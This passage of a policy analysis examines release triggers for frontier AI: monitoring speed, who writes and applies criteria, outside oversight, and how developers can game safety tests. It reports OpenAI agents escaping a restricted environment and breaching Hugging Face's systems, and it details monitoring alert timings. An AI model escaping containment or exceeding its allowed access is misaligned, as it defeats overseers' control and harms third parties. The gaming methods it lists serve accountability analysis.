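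OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It did not specify the safeguards or what would make it confident, so outsiders could not check whether it had met the condition. It is also unclear when the pause ended. Business Today reported at the end of October that OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which suggests that some were under way again. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company may have lifted the pause one project at a time, as it had done with an earlier pause that summer.

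### How fast OpenAI detects a problem

OpenAI has published several figures on its monitoring, all from its own measurements. In August it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm starts after the alert is issued.

According to Business Today, the system flagged the September incident within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. This is faster than OpenAI's target. But the training run was still going after those 18 minutes, and a measure of how quickly OpenAI can limit damage would have to include the time until the model stopped.

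OpenAI also replayed the records of a more serious incident from July, in which its agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff who used their full 30 minutes would still have had more than a day left before the breach.

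That margin will not always exist. The long-horizon model took about an hour to get out of its restricted environment, which is as long as OpenAI's targets allow for an alert and a review combined. In this replay, as in the one for the long-horizon model, OpenAI also had the advantage of having expanded its monitoring after the incident and knowing what to look for. A fairer test would use incidents the system's designers had never seen, and would report false alarms as well as detection times.

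### Criteria written in advance

Nobody seems to have written a criterion beforehand for any of these four restrictions, with one partial exception. OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule in August, and the rule probably covered the training run in which a model reached the internet in September. It did not cover the much wider pause that followed, which OpenAI decided on separately.

The pause in internal work on Astra in August is a useful contrast. Judging Astra's ability was difficult, but OpenAI had already committed to safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so it did not have to work out its response from scratch.

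OpenAI couldn't have written an equally specific criterion for the GPT-4o update because it was not testing for sycophancy. A more general one might have worked, such as a promise to return to the previous version if complaints about the model's behaviour double within 48 hours of an update. The company wouldn't need to foresee what people would complain about. This criterion would cause some needless rollbacks, but these do little harm when the previous version was in use two days earlier and still works.

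Conditions for restoring access take less foresight to write, since the company already knows what went wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote down security requirements for the research systems, such as stronger isolation from the internet, and a significant share of the work on Astra stayed on hold until it met them. Safety research had priority in moving to the new systems. An auditor could check whether a given project has the required isolation much more easily than whether OpenAI is confident.

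## Who sets, applies and reviews the triggers

Control over a trigger consists of four powers: writing the trigger, measuring the indicator, declaring that a model has met the trigger, and changing the trigger later. A company that keeps all four gives up little control by committing to a precise cutoff.

Suppose a policy permits a release only if the model answers fewer than 5% of restricted queries. A new model answers 30 of 500, or 6%, so the company can't release it. Someone with just one of the four powers could have produced the opposite result.

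| Power | What its holder could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Set the cutoff at 1 in 10 from the start | 6% passes |
| Measuring | Add 200 queries that the model always refuses | 30 of 700, or 4.3%, passes |
| Declaring | Rule that six vague replies do not count as answers | 24 of 500, or 4.8%, passes |
| Changing | Raise the cutoff to 7% after seeing the result | 6% passes |

When the person making these choices wants the release, an outsider can't tell whether the choices are honest or just convenient. Each could be honest, since the 200 queries might fill a real gap in the test and the six replies might be useless to an attacker.

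Other industries separate these powers at least partly. An American drug company runs the clinical trials of its own drugs, but the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the results justify approval, and the company can't change the standard after a disappointing trial.

### Inside the companies

At the leading AI developers, people inside the company hold most of the four powers.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
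|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The company | The company | The company |
| Measuring | Staff, who report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff, with METR reviewing some of the conclusions | Staff, who write the safety case |
| Declaring | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Changing | The company | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company |

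OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before making a recommendation, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership can disagree with the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership and is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can delay a launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

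It is less clear which decisions reach these bodies. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. For Astra, the company itself declared that the model had met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive responsible for applying its policy. Under version 2.2, this officer and the chief executive made the final decision about a model's capabilities and safeguards, and also proposed changes to the policy. Having the same two people do both was useful but risky, because they know best where the rules fail. Changes required approval from the board, which first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and who elect some of its directors. The Trust could not veto changes.

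#### How the policies score on governance

In their December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues examined whether such arrangements would satisfy an ordinary risk manager. They scored each of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. With each score, they gave the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

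Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
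| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. Nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to close this gap. Even so, the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Only Anthropic, with 75%, described something like a risk officer in detail.

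Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. They conclude that the policies are more useful for a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

The scores rate companies' documents rather than their behaviour, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly, and a careless one could raise its score by improving how its policy is written. The assessment also gives credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, and it predates the large revisions of 2026.

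### Changing the rules

#### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 (February 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that when careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

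The argument is reasonable, but it replaces a condition about Anthropic's own safeguards with one that also depends on its rivals, and a company can only guess how good its rivals' unreleased models are. The new condition will also rarely apply if a significant lead means more than a few months. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

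Anthropic postponed its next training run even though no rule required it to. This is some evidence that its management will slow down voluntarily, but without a rule it could also decide not to.

Amodei states one remaining condition for a full halt. He believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This trigger is judgement-based, and Anthropic holds all four powers over it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he holds this belief nor how he would find out it was wrong.

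#### Clauses about competitors

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has included a clause, quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk landscape has really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

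The case for such a clause depends on how much additional harm a safeguard prevents. If anyone can get instructions for an attack from a rival's model, a strict filter at OpenAI may prevent little harm while still blocking some legitimate work. Honest customers may even switch to the less safe product.

However, the clause allows a large change. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of harmful requests and a rival's block 90%. OpenAI could relax its filters to 91% and remain the more protective company, although nine times as many harmful requests would get through. If a third company had the same clause, it could then relax its filters to 92%. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn of this kind of collective weakening.

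OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk should prevent the worst of this. But OpenAI makes that assessment itself, while it is losing customers to the rival. Requiring an outside body to confirm the assessment before the change took effect would remove much of the objection. The public acknowledgement also helps because it at least lets outsiders see that the trigger has moved.

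#### OpenAI's framework

The April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks. The first version had a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Removing a category leaves critics with less to compare than moving a cutoff does, because the company may stop measuring the danger at all.

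Constantin reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026 on the grounds that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. In the earlier Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that staff turn on only when they expect danger fails if they underestimate the model.

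OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by the start of December. It classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework. In November, OpenAI described new practices, including safety cases and a demand for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It makes sense to tighten practice before the wording is finished, but in the meantime outsiders have to piece together the current rules from a policy dated April 2025 and a series of announcements, and they can't tell which announcements OpenAI considers binding.

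#### Telling improvement from weakening

Companies have good reasons to revise triggers, since tests go out of date and new dangers appear. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or backing away from them.

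A company could also apply both the old and the new text to its last ten models. If the new text would have changed three decisions, all towards earlier release, readers would know that the revision had loosened the triggers. This would take little work, because the company already has the test results. The comparison would not show how the new text treats dangers that none of the ten models posed.

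Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine is only a millionth of the value of a company worth $1 trillion, but the possibility of any fine gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less in the framework.

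Companies can respond by writing two documents. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy. He regards this as proof that a company will submit one text for the law and keep another "for real". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise covers the company's legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own approach and may go beyond the law. This division lets a company experiment with stricter rules without being fined for every misstep, but regulators are least able to enforce the more ambitious commitments.

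### Giving some of the powers to outsiders

Experts mostly reject letting companies set thresholds alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to say how far they agreed with 98 statements, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD expert network, and the other 111 were AI researchers outside it. A public consultation ran alongside the survey.

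Participants generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce. They worried that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. Most thought that a company whose system exceeds a threshold should say so publicly, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

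The survey is better evidence about who should have a say in setting thresholds than about whether thresholds work. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were an appropriate tool, and they acknowledge that the survey's design may have implied that thresholds were. All questions were optional, and fewer than 130 people answered the ones about who should set thresholds. The survey also predates all the 2026 release decisions, including the government's interventions, which might have changed some participants' minds about giving officials more power.

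"Several groups together" can mean many things, and the candidates below would take over different powers.

#### Auditors

An auditor checks whether a company has followed its rules. The company still writes the trigger, and the auditor reviews how the company measures against it and declares whether it has been met. Auditors can read confidential records and report a conclusion without publishing the details, so auditing suits tests whose questions would help an attacker.

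How useful auditors are depends on how precisely the policy is worded. An auditor can repeat the test if a policy commits a company to release a model only below a certain score, but if the policy says the company "may consider" a pause, the auditor can only confirm that the company considered one. A company that picks and pays its auditor can also pick a lenient one. A public agency could assign auditors instead and collect the fee from the company.

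American law on this is unsettled. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, would bar states from imposing their own auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But in an explanation published on 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, said more protective state laws would stand. The difference matters because states have so far written most of the rules. In February, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill later died in the senate.

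#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an outside organisation, and is meant to see the failed tests and the arguments between colleagues as well as the finished report. Anthropic committed in September to giving evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI followed. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and several companies, advocates similar steps.

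In thezvi's view, companies have not fully kept the commitment. He writes that they let evaluators in but don't show them everything an employee can see, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Evaluators may also be unable to share the evidence they do see, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the company redacted heavily.

Embedded evaluators improve measurement, but they don't declare that a trigger has been met, and the company can ignore them. They also depend on the company for access, and after a year in its offices they may adopt its outlook. A contract could limit these risks by guaranteeing access for a fixed term and letting evaluators report serious concerns to the board or a regulator without the company's permission.

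Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the organisations likely to evaluate AI systems have funding or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. The piece treats this as a scheme to control competitors, which is a much stronger claim than that people in a small field know one another. But a regulator would have to take the weaker claim seriously. It could require evaluators to disclose such ties, and forbid them from evaluating their funders or their funders' direct competitors. In a small field, the second rule might leave very few evaluators.

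#### Government testers

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order in early June 2026 that gave intelligence agencies a role in testing new models. Under the framework that followed, developers can voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before its public release. Masnick (2026), a critic of the administration, reports that officials presented the framework to leading companies in August but did not plan to publish it.

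Government testers can use classified knowledge about attackers that no company has, and they don't profit from a release. But the scheme has three weaknesses. A company that fears the result can decline the test. Companies that were not at the White House meeting have to guess what the testers look for. And 30 days is short when METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to assess a single threshold.

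A second tester is useful mainly if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a company and the government each miss 30% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, 9% get past both. If officials mostly read the company's own test results, they will tend to miss the same models, and the figure will stay close to 30%. Independent errors also delay more safe models. If each tester wrongly objects to 10% of safe models and either objection stops a release, 19% will wait instead of 10%.

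The order made testing voluntary, but the government could already stop a release by other means. Days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. So the United States could officially declare a model too dangerous, but it had no compulsory testing to inform that decision. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to fill this gap with stronger public institutions that evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments.

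#### The EU AI Office

In Europe, companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to supply a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management.

This gives a public body some influence over how triggers are written, which neither auditors nor embedded evaluators have. The AI Office can also compare the companies' frameworks, including how they define the same danger. But each company still chooses its thresholds and runs most of the tests, so the AI Office could find a framework complete without having any independent measurement of the model.

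#### Access tiers run by a regulator

Toh and Jain would take the decision about who gets access away from the developer. Their proposal, MAIAM, sorts AI systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Learning | Education and training | Anyone, possibly anonymously |
| 2, Exploration | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems |
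| 3, Full-scale frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with identity checks and logging |

A system's tier depends on its capability, autonomy, field of use, declared purpose and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these indicates. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its other scores are modest. Declared purpose can raise a system's tier but not lower it, so a developer can't get a frontier model into Tier 1 by calling it a tutor. If the developer has not yet shown that a system is safe, the system may go one tier higher until the developer supplies the evidence.

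Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Developers could do it themselves, which is fast but unverified. Regulators could set legal thresholds, which carry authority but change slowly. Toh and Jain prefer the third, in which an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certifies each system against published criteria.

The proposal places the burden of proof clearly and separates the developer from the decision. But read literally, it puts a frontier model in Tier 3, which is only for vetted organisations, however good the model's filters are. The public versions of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 would have to be withdrawn or replaced with weaker models. Toh and Jain could avoid this by letting a regulator certify a filtered product separately from the model behind it. The regulator would then have to judge the filters, which is the difficult part of the decision today.

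### The power to block a release

Amodei proposes shifting responsibility for declaring that a trigger has been met to the government. In June 2026, he compared AI models to aircraft and argued for technical tests and audits, with a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards. His November essay extends this proposal to activity inside the company.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. A government agency, or third parties that it licenses, would test and audit the models. According to Hot Air, the tests and audits would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security, along with attempts to break the protection of the model's weights.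 The authorities could follow a defined administrative procedure to block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk, or if it reached a certain level of capability without safety and security standards to match.

The proposal covers internal use because a release decision comes too late to prevent some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not part of any public product, so an agency that could act only at the public launch would have had no decision to make about them.

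Amodei would leave other checks in place. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants a company that complies with it to still be open to lawsuits if it failed to take reasonable care. The risk of being sued would give a company a reason to keep looking for dangers after an agency has approved its model, especially if the agency's test is poor.

#### Who checks the officials

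The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whose company Argil makes AI video software, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker relays his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch. Le Pogam also expects the large companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out newcomers.

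A government that dislikes a company or its politics could punish it by blocking a release. The Commerce Department's order of June gives this worry some support because, according to Anthropic, it gave no details. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns against overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power. Amodei's "defined administrative procedure" is the right kind of answer, but the principle leaves out the details that would provide most of the protection. The agency could be required to publish a standard beforehand, give written reasons, and lift the block after 30 days unless an independent panel or a court upholds it. It could still act on the first day in an emergency.

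The complaint about newcomers is weaker. Amodei's principles would apply to companies developing models at or near the frontier, so a small firm building products on other companies' models would not need the lawyers. A new developer approaching the frontier would need them, but by then it would already be spending enormous sums on computing.

Officials may also lack the expertise. The comparison with aircraft understates this problem, because aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident investigations and well-understood physics, whereas AI testers disagree about which tests matter. The people who understand the newest models best mostly work for the companies that made them. Licensed third parties could help, which is presumably why Amodei includes them. thezvi doubts that this is enough. He argues that the major developers already test their models and use outside testers, so he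 wants Anthropic to explain how a bad result would lead to consequences.

#### Blocking and choosing

Altman's objection to "the government picking the customers" for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with giving an agency the power to block a model. An agency that approves customers one by one can reward friends, and a company left off the list will struggle to prove why it was excluded. Blocking a model treats every customer alike, and the agency can justify the decision by a standard for the model.

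In practice, blocking a release may be hard to separate from choosing customers. When an agency blocks a very useful model, hospitals and power companies will ask for exceptions, and the agency will be choosing customers again. In June, the government restored Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations before anyone else. A rule could limit the agency's role in these choices by describing the eligible groups in advance, such as electricity grid operators that meet a stated security standard, and leaving the developer to check individual applicants.

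#### Too much and too little

Amodei has met resistance from both directions. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams) reports that some safety experts think the proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed rule, but someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful.

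Congress may soon take this up. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that their leaders have supported calls for legislation. Any bill would still have to get past a president who has dismissed such calls.

Others object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A leader does gain if everyone has to slow down, which is a reason to examine each rule for hidden advantages. But that gain is little evidence for or against independent testing. Amodei himself writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology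 companies as a complete solution.

#### A delay that nobody can check

Lotz reports that Amodei said no security incident had caused Anthropic to postpone its training run, and that the company had acted in advance. Outsiders can't confirm this, and a company whose computers or data were not ready in November could have announced the same six-week postponement.

OpenAI's head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said in September that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Yet under the disclosure rules OpenAI published that day, researchers report an incident to the company's own senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI says it plans to develop more objective criteria with outsiders.

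A fairly simple arrangement would do for delays. Before each large training run, the developer would tell an embedded evaluator the planned start date, how much computing it had reserved, and what safety work it intended to finish first. If the company later announced a delay, the evaluator could confirm that the date had moved and the computers had been available, and report whether the safety work was done, without revealing anything about the model.

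## How people can meet a criterion without meeting its purpose

The purpose of a safety test is to get a company to make its model safer, but the company can also pass by changing the result without reducing the danger, which is often cheaper. Companies sometimes do this unintentionally, so a misleading result is not proof of cheating.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now use Goodhart's law more broadly, to mean that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens. In their basic model, which closely resembles a discrete trigger, a regulator who can't observe the true goal observes a proxy instead and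 permits everything for which the proxy reaches a cutoff.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from a release criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for luck | The safest-looking of 20 candidate models is probably less safe than its score |
| Extremal | The proxy and the goal stop moving together at extreme values | Hacking puzzles predict real attacks for weak models, but not for models that solve nearly all the puzzles |
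| Causal | Someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal | Staff add a filter for the exact wording of the test questions |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy | A product team that wants to launch chooses a test on which the model will look harmless |

The regressional variant is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. Suppose models' true safety averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and a test adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. The best estimate for a model that scores 90 is then

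70 + 20 × 100/(100 + 25) = 86.

The company reports its score honestly and still overstates the model's safety by four points on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how bad the problem gets depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. If large gaps between the score and the goal are extremely rare, a very high score still mostly reflects real quality, but if they are fairly common, the highest scores increasingly come from the gaps. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless, and strong when it does harm. For example, raising a model's refusal rate on a fixed list of questions from 98% to 100% may be useless, but it does harm if the model also starts refusing to help people repair a security flaw.

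The adversarial variant includes what economists call the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Requiring a developer to fix 1,000 security issues before a release could have a similar effect, because the developer's staff would reach the number fastest by splitting large issues into small ones.

### What developers can do

Developers have at least seven ways to meet a criterion without reducing the danger. The public evidence for them is uneven.

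| Method | Evidence that AI developers have used it |
|---|---|
| Choose favourable tests | Opportunity only |
| Test with weak elicitation | Opportunity only |
| Report the best of many runs | It was possible on a public leaderboard, and some developers tested many versions there |
| Train on material close to the test | Models have seen public test material, but nobody has shown intent |
| Stay just below a cutoff | None in AI, but good evidence from other industries |
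| Rename a product or stage | Opportunity only |
| Revise a definition | Companies have revised their policies, and people dispute their motives |

#### Choosing the test and how hard to try

Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on their own unpublished tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company could run five reasonable hacking tests and report only the two with the least worrying results, and nobody outside would know about the other three. If one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger, its rivals come under pressure to match it.

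Weak elicitation is even harder to spot, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester didn't try hard to draw it out. Since models did better on the simulated network attack with a larger token budget, a company could test with only a small budget and truthfully report the lower score. Five of the twelve policies METR compared don't promise thorough elicitation, but this doesn't show that any of the five companies tested weakly, let alone on purpose.

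#### The best of many runs

The clearest data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March.

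Singh and colleagues measured how much a developer could gain by submitting several copies or versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was luck, but a developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

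With a margin of error of 20 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The gain should be larger when the versions differ. The paper also simulates this but gives conflicting figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so they can't say how much the practice raised Meta's published result. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they started the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than rivals' models. But most of their data are public, and the experiment with identical copies is simple and hard to dispute.

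A developer can test several versions of a model until one gets the score it wants. That is a high score on Chatbot Arena, which measures which answers people like, and a low score on a danger test. Suppose a rule requires a model to answer fewer than 5% of restricted queries. A model that would answer 6% in the long run has about a 15% chance of passing a 500-query test by luck. If the company tests five slightly different versions, each with new queries, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 55%. With ten versions, it is about 80%.

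The site also didn't require the version on the leaderboard to be the one that customers could buy. A release criterion has the same loophole unless it requires the company to test the exact model it releases, together with its filters.

#### Training on the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model has to fix a real bug from a public software project. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems that distort the score in opposite directions.

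Many models had seen the material in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini could do it when given only a problem's identification number. This shows that the models had seen the material, but not that their developers intended them to, since many companies train on the public code from which the problems come.

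The scoring was also faulty. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

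Those 82 problems are about 16% of the set. If a model could not solve any of them fairly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published result had reached 80.9%. Further gains would then depend increasingly on remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the checks required but the description omitted, and the software version that had introduced it.

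The audit is more credible because OpenAI was criticising its own test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also rates the test as flawed. But the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the share of faulty problems in the rest of the set is probably lower.

A model that remembers the answers to a test of dangerous abilities looks more dangerous than it is, which is the opposite of what a company hoping to release it wants. It is more worrying if a company trains a model to refuse questions like those on a safety test. An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how narrow the effect of training on test-like material can be. When they raised the share of material from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%, keeping the total amount of training fixed, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Similarly, a model could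 learn to refuse test-like questions and still answer a criminal who phrases them differently.

No developer is publicly known to have done this to pass a release criterion. Cheating is also hard to distinguish from ordinary repair. When testers find a weakness, the company should fix it, but if it then repeats the same test, the result will make the system look better than it is.

#### Just below the cutoff

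Economists can detect evasion of a cutoff without knowing anybody's motives. In France, firms take on many additional legal duties when they reach 50 employees. Without the cutoff, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

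The equivalent in AI would be a cluster of models trained with slightly less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Nobody seems to have documented one, and it would be hard to detect because there are far fewer frontier models than French firms. Suppose ten models fall within 10% of the threshold, and each is equally likely to land on either side by chance. Nine or more would land below it only about 1% of the time, so that result would be suspicious. With five models, four or more would land below it about 19% of the time, so that result could easily be due to chance.

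Staying below a cutoff can also be what the lawmaker wanted. If a company trains a smaller, weaker model to avoid extra duties, the public faces less danger. The company is gaming the cutoff if it lowers the measured number without making the model less capable, for example by moving work into a phase that the measure leaves out.

#### Names and definitions

If a policy requires a safety case before "general availability", a company could open its model to ten million people and call this an extended preview. It could also give a slightly retrained model a new name and claim that an earlier promise covered only the old model. Google and OpenAI have both released close relatives of models they had withheld, but there is no evidence that they chose the names to avoid a criterion. A policy can mostly prevent this if it defines a stage by who has access and what they can do, for example "more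 than 10,000 users outside the company".

Developers can also get around the purpose of a criterion more openly by revising a definition. Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped categories of danger from their policies, and people disagree about whether these changes improved or weakened the policies.

### Applicants for trusted access

When a trigger depends on who the user is, users can game it too. An applicant can present false credentials, and an approved user can share an account or have it stolen.

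OpenAI asks applicants to Daybreak, its programme for security work, for identification and a professional reason. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Individuals have to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The check makes it harder to use a false identity, but it can't show what someone with a genuine identity and job intends to do.

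A market in ordinary accounts already exists. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Google's security analysts found criminals selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. Researchers at the security company Okta found one reseller with 881 users, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a network that illegally sells access to leading American models in China. These sources don't show anyone selling trusted accounts, which would presumably be worth more.

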